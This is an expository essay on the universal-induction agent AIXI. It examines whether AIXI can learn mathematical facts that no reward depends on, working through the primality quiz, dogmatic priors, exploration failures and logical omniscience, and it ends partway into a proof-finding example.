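# Universal induction agents and mathematical facts outside the reward signal

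## Universal induction, AIXI and the question

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that starts out ignorant of the world. It learns by acting and observing what happens, and at every step it takes the action expected to lead to the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a long introduction. AIXI's setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, and its learning method is universal induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

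AIXI requires unlimited computation, so no computer can run it, and researchers study it as a limiting case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. If AIXI cannot learn something, faster computers alone will not help an agent with the same design learn it.

AIXI learns from its observations and rewards, which makes mathematics an odd case for it. Whether 2,147,483,647 is prime does not depend on anything in the agent's surroundings, and perhaps no reward will ever depend on it. What can AIXI learn about such a fact, and could not knowing it ever make AIXI miss a reward that a person would have earned? Both questions need some formal definitions before they have a precise meaning.

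### Actions, percepts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In the notation of *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the agent chooses an action $a_t$ at time step $t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$ from the environment. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, a number in a fixed range such as 0 to 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a function that maps every possible history to the agent's next action. The environment is everything outside the agent, including any person who hands out the rewards.

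Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. Each writes on one tape and reads from the other, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot read. So the reward reaches the agent only as part of a percept. Suppose a teacher poses sums and gives a reward of 1 for each right answer. The agent receives the 1 but not the rule behind it, "reward correct sums", which it has to infer from the pattern of rewards. Rewards can also be very sparse. In chess, they might all be zero until the end of the game.

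### Programs and the universal prior

To infer a rule, the agent needs a set of candidate rules and an initial estimate of how plausible each one is. Solomonoff proposed using every rule that a computer program can express.

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that Turing argued such a machine can compute anything a human clerk could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, much as an ordinary computer can run any software.

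The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a chosen universal machine. A string of one million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no description is much shorter than the full list. Switching to another universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two.

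Solomonoff's universal prior, $M$, turns this idea of simplicity into probabilities. Imagine feeding a universal machine a program made of fair coin flips, and let the machine print its output symbol by symbol without ever taking a symbol back. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The sum counts each program once, without any unused bits added at its end. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1/1024, and a particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Every program that fits the data stays in the sum, but shorter programs count for more. The predicted probability that symbol $a$ comes next after $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

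Some programs print $x$ and then print nothing more. They add to $M(x)$ but not to the probability of any continuation, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to less than $M(x)$. If $M(x)$ were 0.010, the two continuations might have 0.006 and 0.003, with 0.001 lost. A probability assignment that allows this kind of loss is called a semimeasure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards the loss as mainly a formal necessity, though some have tried to interpret it, for instance as the chance that the world ends.

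The most important property of $M$ is dominance. For any other semimeasure $\nu$ that a program can approximate from below (a notion explained further on), there is a fixed fraction $c > 0$ such that $M(x) \geq c\,\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. This means that $M$ always assigns data at least a fixed share of the probability that $\nu$ assigns it. Sterkenburg argues that dominance is what provably makes $M$ a good predictor, and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything to the explanation. That seems right as far as the theorems go, and it is a reason to be cautious about crediting AIXI's powers to Occam's razor.

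### How fast the universal prior learns

Suppose the data are an infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ that some $k$-bit program prints, for example the binary digits of π. Call $1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ the error at step $t$: it is the probability that $M$ withholds from the symbol that actually comes next, given all the earlier ones. The sum of all the errors, over the whole infinite sequence, obeys

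$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \;\leq\; k\ln 2 + \text{constant}$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound for $M$ in this form, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves the general version in a few lines. For any number $a$ between 0 and 1, $1-a$ is at most $-\ln a$, so each error is at most $-\ln M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is $M(x_{1:n})$, the probability of the whole string so far. The errors up to step $n$ therefore total at most $-\ln M(x_{1:n})$. The $k$-bit program alone contributes $2^{-k}$ to $M(x_{1:n})$ for every $n$, so this total never exceeds $-\ln 2^{-k} = k\ln 2$. The extra constant arises when one measures $k$ in a different programming language from the one used to define $M$, because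 a translator of $c$ bits adds $c\ln 2$ to the bound.

With $k = 100$, the bound is $100 \times 0.693$, or about 69, plus the constant. Each time $M$ gives the true next symbol a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.5 to the total being bounded. Ignoring the constant, this can happen at most 138 times in the infinite sequence. A 1,000-bit program raises the bound to about 693, plus the constant.

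Two features of the bound matter for mathematics. First, it does not depend on the program's running time, so a program that needs a billion years for each digit counts the same as a quick one of equal length. Second, it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If a rule makes its first distinctive prediction at step ten million, $M$ can still get that step wrong.

The method also applies to data that involve chance. If a computable probability law $\mu$ generates the sequence, the expected squared differences between $M$'s probabilities and the true ones have a finite sum, at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, as Hutter reports in the 2003 introduction. For a fair coin, the probability $M$ assigns to heads approaches one half. $M$ still can't predict the individual flips, since even a predictor that knew the law exactly couldn't do so.

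### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

A predictor only watches, while AIXI also acts, so its programs have to take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule on one line. In cycle $k$ the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

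The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. Given a sequence of actions, $q$ produces a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that reproduce the percepts the agent has already received and go on to produce one particular future. A program that would have printed something else at any point in the past drops out for good, and all of AIXI's learning consists of this elimination. (Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.)

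The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward in that future, from now until the horizon $m$, the last cycle whose reward counts. Other versions drop the fixed horizon and give later rewards progressively less weight. The sums and maxima to the left of the bracket alternate. Each sum averages over possible percepts, and each maximum picks the agent's best reply to what it has perceived. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, but with an opponent in place of an uncertain world. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan.

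AIXI's actions can be a misleading guide to its beliefs, as a toy case shows. Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 1. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for pulling left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for pulling right. AIXI therefore pulls right, even though it assigns an 80% probability to getting nothing from that lever, so it would be wrong to infer from its choice that it considers the longer program more likely.

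With more cycles left, pulling the right lever would also help AIXI learn, because the outcome reveals which program is true. AIXI needs no separate drive to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later than exploring gives up now, and it stops once it is sure enough.

### What AIXI is best at

AIXI is optimal in the sense that, by construction, no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments in the mixture, weighted by the universal prior. It does not get the most reward in every individual environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since systems that start with knowledge of roads and traffic do better on Earth, even if they do worse in other environments.

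Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of universal machine can permanently cripple AIXI. For any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", there is a prior that puts half its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The rest of the prior can be as broad as before, so the prior is still universal. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never gathers the evidence that would refute its belief that deviating ends all reward.

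Sequence predictors do not have this problem, since changing the universal machine adds only a constant number of errors. AIXI does, because it learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes but generally not of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from other agents, even one that always takes the same action.

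These results make it easy to find a task at which a human beats AIXI. The human wins if they have years of experience at a job that is new to AIXI, or if the task contains a trap that only the human knows about. Neither advantage has anything to do with mathematics. We could learn something about logical facts only from a failure that persisted even when AIXI had long practice, a sensible universal machine and the same access to evidence as the human.

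### What programs can and cannot compute

Some mathematical facts are within reach of a program and some are not, and the theory grades the difference.

A function is *computable* if some program returns its value for every input and then stops. Primality is an example, because a program can divide the number by every smaller number above 1 and check whether any division leaves no remainder. This may take a long time, but it always finishes.

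The best-known function that no program computes comes from the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Some cases are easy, but settling others would mean solving a mathematical problem. For example, a program that tests the odd numbers in turn and stops when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, halts exactly if such an odd number exists. If some program $H$ gave the right answer in all cases, one could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program, uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping for ever if it halts and stopping if it does not. Given its own text, $D$ would then halt exactly if $H$'s answer is that it does not, which contradicts the assumption that $H$ is always right, so no such $H$ exists.

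A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate its value ever more closely from below, even if nobody can tell how far off the estimate still is. An example is the function that assigns 1 to a program that halts and 0 to one that does not. To approximate it, one starts with an estimate of 0, runs the program, and changes the estimate to 1 if the program halts. The estimate never falls and is eventually correct, but while it is 0, nobody can tell whether it will stay there. $M(x)$ is also lower semicomputable, because one can run all programs in parallel for longer and longer and add each program's weight once its output is found to start with $x$. Kolmogorov complexity is instead approximated from above, by searching for ever shorter programs.

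A function is *limit computable* if a program can keep issuing guesses that eventually settle on the right value, with no signal when they have settled. The guesses may go up or down. For example, suppose all programs are numbered and we want to know which of the first thousand is the last to stop, ignoring those that never do. We can run them all in step and always guess the one that stopped most recently. The guess can change at most a thousand times, so it eventually becomes right and stays right. No program can detect when this has happened. Anyone who had the answer could run the thousand programs until that one stopped, and would then know that those still running will never stop. $M$'s predictions are also limit computable. The estimates of both numbers in the ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$ increase over time, so the estimate of the ratio can rise and fall on its way to the limit. Leike and Hutter,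 in the paper on computability, call such a procedure an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can interrupt it at any time and read off a provisional answer.

$M$ is incomputable because it learns every computable sequence, which no computable method can do. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. AIXI is also incomputable, although how incomputable it is depends on details of its definition.

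### The reward-giver as a physical thing

So far we have assumed that the environments are programs. A real teacher with real coins is not obviously a program, but the *physical Church–Turing thesis* connects the two. It holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process, given enough time and, if the process involves chance, random bits.

This is a claim about nature, which further discoveries could refute. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) describes it as unproven but the default hypothesis in physics and computer science. If the thesis is true, the paper notes, nobody can build a lamp whose flashes spell out which programs halt. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that there is strictly a separate thesis for each physical theory, so it could be true of one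 theory and false of another. The thesis does not concern speed, so it is compatible with most experts' expectation that quantum computers will do some things efficiently that Turing machines can only do slowly.

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a bold version of the thesis, which covers everything a physical system does, from a modest one, which covers only the functions that physical systems can compute, and defends the modest one. The modest version looks sufficient for the argument if a teacher marks answers by a rule and rewards them accordingly, since marking by a rule is computing a function. The argument would need the bold version if the rewards came from a source whose behaviour follows no usable rule.

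Call a task physically realisable if somebody could set it up in the actual world, including the source of the reward, such as a teacher, a vending machine or a lottery terminal. The reward depends on the agent's actions, the internal state of its source, and perhaps chance. Given the thesis, some program reproduces this dependence, using random bits in place of chance. The program has a finite length, so AIXI's mixture gives it a positive weight before the agent has observed anything. This holds even if the reward depends on a Geiger counter. No program prints the exact record of the counter's clicks in advance, but a short program that draws random bits can reproduce their statistics, which are all that anyone could learn about them.

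The conclusion depends on the premise that nature is computable. Sterkenburg finds this premise hard to evaluate. Genewein and colleagues rely on it to bring all physically realisable environments under AIXI's optimality result, but acknowledge that it is somewhat disputed. They mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. If Penrose is right, some payers may not be in any mixture of programs.

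### The question

AIXI's formula does not refer to proof, axioms or deduction. In his 2012 survey, Hutter acknowledges that logical reasoning is not part of the design. He writes that it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so helps it collect reward, but he does not prove that it does. A human mathematician, by contrast, can work out that a number is prime without being rewarded for the answer. By the thesis, any source of reward for such answers that could really exist is already one of AIXI's hypotheses, which counts against the suspicion that some task could turn the mathematician's apparent advantage into higher reward.

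The question is whether there is a physically realisable task at which a human can learn to earn the reward but AIXI keeps failing, even with the same percepts, a reasonable universal machine and unlimited practice. If there is, could AIXI be failing because it does not know a logical fact, meaning one that follows from definitions and axioms or from running a computation? AIXI has unlimited computing power, so the question excludes logical uncertainty, the doubt that remains when a reasoner has not had time to finish a calculation.

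## What it means for a fact to lie outside the reward signal

AIXI learns to predict its observations as well as its rewards, so it may get usable evidence about a mathematical fact that no reward depends on. How much it learns about the fact depends on where this evidence appears and on what we count as learning.

### Where a mathematical fact can show up

The simplest case is a fact that determines the reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's latest action correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". The agent has to answer "prime" at step 7 and "composite" at step 8. Every reward is evidence about the rule, and at step 2,147,483,647 the agent's reward depends on whether that number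 is prime.

A fact can also have consequences for what an agent observes but not for its rewards. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Suppose a computer within the agent's view tries one combination of numbers after another and switches on a lamp if it ever finds a solution, while the agent's rewards depend on something else. The theorem implies that the agent will see the lamp stay dark as long as the device works properly.

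Some facts would affect an agent's percepts only if it took an action that it never takes. For example, pressing a button might slightly reduce the agent's reward and make a computer display the factors of $2^{67}-1$, which are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. An agent that never presses the button receives exactly the percepts it would have received if the button did nothing.

Finally, a fact may have no effect on any percept. An example is the digit of π at position $10^{1000}$ in an environment where nothing calculates the digit or depends on it. The agent will receive no evidence about the digit, whatever it does.

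The same fact can fall into different categories in different environments. Fermat's Last Theorem starts to affect the reward if somebody offers the agent a bet on whether the lamp will light, and the factors of $2^{67}-1$ no longer show up anywhere once somebody takes the button away. Asking whether a theorem lies outside the reward signal therefore makes little sense without describing the agent's environment.

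### Believing a statement and acting as if it were true

For an agent, learning that 341 is composite could mean either coming to assign a high probability to the statement or coming to act as it would if the statement were true.

AIXI's formula does not provide for the first sense because it assigns probabilities to percepts, not sentences. One can extend these probabilities to more complicated events, which Cohen and colleagues define as sets of infinite histories. If the percepts are single bits, "only finitely many of the bits are 1s" is an event, and so is "the bits are the binary expansion of π". But "341 is composite" is true in every history, so it does not distinguish between them. Treated as an event, it is the set of all histories, which has the full probability before the agent has observed anything. A false arithmetical statement would start at zero. On this reading AIXI is certain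 of every mathematical truth from the outset and has none left to learn, but only because we defined the probability that way.

A more useful substitute is the probability of a percept that depends on the fact, such as the lamp lighting up. This still differs from the probability of the theorem, because a short circuit could also light the lamp. An agent could therefore give the lamp a 1% chance of lighting without doubting Fermat's Last Theorem. Predicting confidently and correctly that the lamp will stay dark is also little evidence that the agent believes the theorem. A program that simulates the whole search produces the same percepts forever as a much shorter program for a lamp that never lights. AIXI would expect darkness mainly because the lamp has always been dark.

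The result would be different if the computer printed the prime numbers in order. AIXI would have to put most of its weight on programs that generate the primes, or at least have matched them so far, to keep predicting the next number correctly. (Whether it could still learn such a rule if the primes were surrounded by unpredictable data is a separate question.) So AIXI can learn to predict the consequences of a mathematical fact from observations without reward, but how much mathematics this requires depends on how rich those consequences are.

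Acting as if a statement were true is a property of the agent's policy, and it can occur without prediction, just as prediction can occur without it. A machine with a stored table of answers can act correctly on every question in the table without predicting anything. AIXI may predict the lamp perfectly and never show it, because none of its rewards depend on the lamp, so the prediction gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. We could get AIXI to reveal the prediction by rewarding correct forecasts, but then the fact would no longer lie outside the reward signal. Rewarding the behaviour may be enough if only the behaviour matters, and Stuart Armstrong's proposal to train AIXI through reward operates at that level.

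### Two rules that part at 341

Even when a fact affects the reward, more than one rule may fit the rewards. Suppose a teacher goes through the odd numbers from 3 upwards, asks whether each is prime or composite, and gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Of the 169 odd numbers from 3 to 339, 67 are prime and 102 are composite.

True primality fits all 169 verdicts, and so does the Fermat test to base 2, which gives the verdict "prime" if dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1, and "composite" otherwise. For $n = 7$, $2^6 = 64$ leaves a remainder of 1, so the verdict is "prime". For $n = 9$, $2^8 = 256$ leaves a remainder of 4, so the verdict is "composite". Every odd prime passes the test, by Fermat's little theorem, but some composite numbers pass too, and the smallest is 341. Since $2^{10} = 1024 = 3 \times 341 + 1$, dividing $2^{10}$ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, and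 so does dividing $2^{340} = (2^{10})^{34}$. The test therefore gives the verdict "prime", although $341 = 11 \times 31$.

AIXI's mixture contains programs for both rules. Each program predicts every reward correctly up to 339, so neither drops out, and the ratio of their weights stays what it was at the start. The lessons remove only other candidates, such as the rule that every odd number is prime. The ratio therefore depends only on the lengths of the two programs, and the program for the wrong rule may well be shorter. In Python, the condition for the Fermat test is `2**(n-1)%n==1`, which has 13 characters, while a plain version of true primality, `all(n%d for d in range(2,n))`, has 28. On another universal machine, the order could be reversed.

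Suppose the program for the Fermat test is 3 bits shorter, and ignore all other programs. The weights are then in the ratio 8 to 1, so when the teacher asks about 341, AIXI expects a reward of 8/9 for "prime" and 1/9 for "composite", and answers "prime". If the teacher marks by true primality, AIXI gets no reward for this answer and the Fermat test is permanently removed from the mixture, so the misleading prior causes no further losses.

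AIXI might need a few more corrections if the difference in length were bigger. A program for "the Fermat test, except at 341" also fits the correction at 341, and if true primality took 100 bits more than the Fermat test, the patched rule could still be shorter. It would fail at 561, the next composite number that passes the test, and a rule with two exceptions would fail at 645. Each exception makes the program longer, so after a limited number of mistakes true primality is the shortest rule left. This illustrates the general bound on prediction errors.

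Suppose the teacher also uses the Fermat test, perhaps because it is quick, and rewards the answer "prime" for 341. AIXI will learn to answer "prime" for 341, 561 and 645, and it will earn the full reward. It will have correctly learned which answer the teacher rewards. If it also watched somebody arrange 341 pebbles in 11 equal rows, it could easily predict that the last row would be full. A human pupil who knew the factors would think the teacher was wrong, but would have to give the same answer to get the reward.

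Ordinary practice might not expose the difference either. More than 11.4 billion odd numbers below 25 billion are composite, and only 21,853 of them pass the test. If the teacher picked odd numbers at random from this range, the two rules would give different answers about once in 570,000 questions. If the teacher never asked about a number above 339, the rules would always give the same answer, and AIXI's odds would stay at 8 to 1. No percept would then depend on which rule the teacher had in mind, and AIXI could not lose any reward by getting it wrong.

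### The value of actions not taken

The quiz has only two answers, one of which is right, so a pupil who gets no reward for "prime" can infer that "composite" would have been rewarded. Most environments don't reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states precisely what a Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns in these environments. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi_M(h_t)$ be the corresponding estimate under the agent's universal mixture. If the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability one

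$$V^\pi_M(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

This is *on-policy* convergence, meaning that the agent eventually estimates the value of its own behaviour correctly. The proof uses dominance, which makes the mixture's predictions converge to those of $\mu$ as data accumulate.

The theorem does not imply that the agent behaves well. If AIXI underestimates the value of a better policy, it may never correct the estimate. For example, pressing the button that prints the factors of $2^{67}-1$ could also earn a reward, but an agent that expected to lose reward by pressing it would never press it, and so would never learn this.

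The priors that Leike and Hutter call dogmatic can trap an agent in a chosen policy $\pi$. Such a prior gives weight $1/2$ to the environment described earlier, which punishes any departure from $\pi$, and weight $\varepsilon/2$ to an ordinary universal mixture, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.001. While the agent follows $\pi$, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ can bring a reward only if the agent is not in the punishing environment, so the agent values departing at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as the expected value of following $\pi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, the agent keeps following it.

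Suppose the teacher in the quiz now marks by true primality, and the chosen policy is "always answer composite". This policy earns a reward on 102 of the first 169 questions, and on a larger share later, as primes become rarer. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, AIXI therefore never answers anything else. It still observes which answers earn no reward, and since these are exactly the ones about primes, the theorem on prediction implies that it learns to predict, for each odd number, whether the number is prime. AIXI has then learned primality as far as its predictions are concerned, but its behaviour doesn't show this, because it answers "composite" even when it predicts that the answer will earn nothing.

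The trap works only if the agent cares about later rewards. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the very next reward. In the quiz, such an agent would soon meet a prime for which it expected almost no reward for answering "composite". Since it had little reward to lose, it would answer "prime", and it would learn from the reward of 1 that the threat was false.

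It is hard to find a criterion that rules out dogmatic priors as unnatural. One proposal is to accept a universal machine only if it can run the programs of a standard machine with a short translator. But for the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Leike and Hutter's formula gives a translator of only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy that the dogmatic prior favours, but that description can be very short too. And the proposal doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which an agent with a fixed lifetime is indifferent between all policies. The machine behind it reads a string of random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so on average no action leads to better percepts than any other.

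### Why a better prior is not enough

A sensible prior avoids these extreme cases, but the underlying problem remains. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal, at least in a weak sense, in all computable environments. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero. In 2010 Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. His result holds for every fixed prior, so choosing a different universal machine doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

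Leike's thesis contains a short version of the argument. It uses an environment with two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying always gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring leads into a corridor without rewards, and the later the agent enters, the longer the corridor, so that it takes up nearly all of the future the agent cares about. If AIXI explored infinitely often, the true value of its policy at each late entry would be close to zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its own estimate of that value. But the true environment starts with some weight $w$ in the mixture, and its weight never falls below $w$ because it predicts every percept correctly. In this environment the agent could get 1/2 by staying, so AIXI must value its best plan at $w/2$ or more. This contradicts the near-zero estimate, so AIXI can explore only finitely many times.

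The second half of the argument changes the environment after this step. From then on, exploring gives a reward of 1, while staying still gives 1/2. AIXI doesn't observe the change because it always stays still, so it loses half of the available reward forever. The altered environment is computable and has always had a positive weight, but too small a weight for AIXI to expect a gain from exploring again. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The ability to stop exploring when sure enough, which Genewein and colleagues contrast with exploration for novelty's sake, also makes AIXI miss such opportunities.

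Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example for a Bayesian agent with far fewer hypotheses than AIXI. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button gives no reward before some unknown step and a reward of 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving one from the start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting steps. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

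At the start, one try of the second button is worth at least $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the first, so the agent explores. But if it tries the second button at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that this button never gives a reward becomes 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never presses it again.

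We can make the starting step depend on a mathematical fact. Suppose the second button gives reward from step 341 onward because its builder chose the first composite number that passes the Fermat test. An agent that gave up on it after step 100 will miss this reward even if it can compute 341 instantly, because it has no evidence connecting the number with the button. A person with the same two buttons and no further information would have no such evidence either, and could do better only by being more curious or more stubborn. So this kind of failure, even if it lasts forever, doesn't show that AIXI is ignorant of any mathematics.

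It also has exceptions. Leike reports that in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if its planning horizon keeps growing. It can then explore everything again with little loss, because the exploration takes up an ever smaller part of that horizon.

### Adding exploration, and what it costs

One can repair the defect by making the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. *BayesExp*, an agent designed by Lattimore, behaves like AIXI until the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a slowly falling threshold, then only gathers information for a while. It is weakly asymptotically optimal under suitable conditions on its horizon. In Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a time as if it were the true one, and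 then draws again. Because the true environment never loses all its probability, the agent keeps returning to it. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives Thompson sampling as its example of a remedy for AIXI's bad priors.

A third agent, Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more, and achieves the strong form of optimality if its horizon is bounded. Neither Inq nor any other agent with this guarantee for all computable environments is computable.

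The newest proposal, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), defines a simpler agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of its environment, and acts at random in a fixed fraction of steps. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's shortfall eventually stays below any positive margin chosen in advance. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this in every computable environment for a margin below 1/4. Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. This condition is delicate because the relation depends on how the agent behaves.

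Exploration is dangerous in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often, unless its true environment offers near-maximal rewards for ever. This is because, for any course of action and any number of failed attempts, some computable environment gives perfect rewards for ever after one more attempt. An agent with a guarantee for all computable environments cannot ignore this possibility. If one of the things it can try would destroy it, then with probability one it either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable that AIXI tends to give up on exploration, and it's hard to disagree.

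Cohen and colleagues' alternative is to let someone else explore. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if it is given a history that contains enough exploration, whoever chose the actions. Their agent, *Mentee*, sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from it. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward. If its horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, it performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

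The mentor could be human. If a person can earn the reward in a computable environment by pressing buttons that AIXI would not press, an agent much like AIXI can learn to do at least as well by sometimes letting the person act. This is true even if the person chose the buttons using mathematics that the agent had not learned from rewards.

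## Questions a program can settle

In the primality quiz, AIXI needed rewards to learn which rule the teacher was using. Once nearly all the weight in its mixture belongs to programs for true primality, it can answer correctly for numbers it has never seen, because each hypothesis is a program and AIXI's formula uses that program's output however long it takes to compute.

Idealised AIXI therefore has little to learn about decidable mathematics, meaning questions that some program is certain to answer. It has to learn from its percepts which program describes its surroundings, but not what that program computes.

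Hutter illustrates this with code-breaking. In the RSA cipher, the public key is a number $n$, the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the primes can decrypt a message quickly, while everybody else must first factor $n$, which is extremely slow for large keys. Hutter points out that decryption is still easy for AIXI. "Factor $n$, then decrypt with the factors" is a short program, so AIXI needs only a little evidence to learn it, and the running time doesn't count. He regards separating the data an agent needs from the computing time it needs as a key insight behind the theory.

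### Logical omniscience

*Logical omniscience* is the idealisation that a reasoner who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them. No human comes close to it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He describes the problem of logical omniscience, a term used by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, as the problem of giving a formal account of knowledge in which people can learn something new by thinking alone.

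Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can name the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowledge often consists in having a reasonably fast method for a whole family of questions. We have such a method for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them. This account doesn't help describe AIXI, which can use any method that finishes, however slow.

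Ordinary probability theory assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) identifies this assumption as an issue that AIXI ignores. Since AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts rather than sentences, its omniscience consists of knowing the consequences of each hypothesis and of each plan under each hypothesis. It does not know which hypothesis is true.

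### A game of finding proofs

A small game shows how these two kinds of consequences work together. A screen displays a composite number, and the agent types up to five symbols, each a digit or the sign ×. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the agent typed two numbers greater than 1 whose product is the number on the screen, and 0 otherwise. A rewarded string proves that the number is composite.

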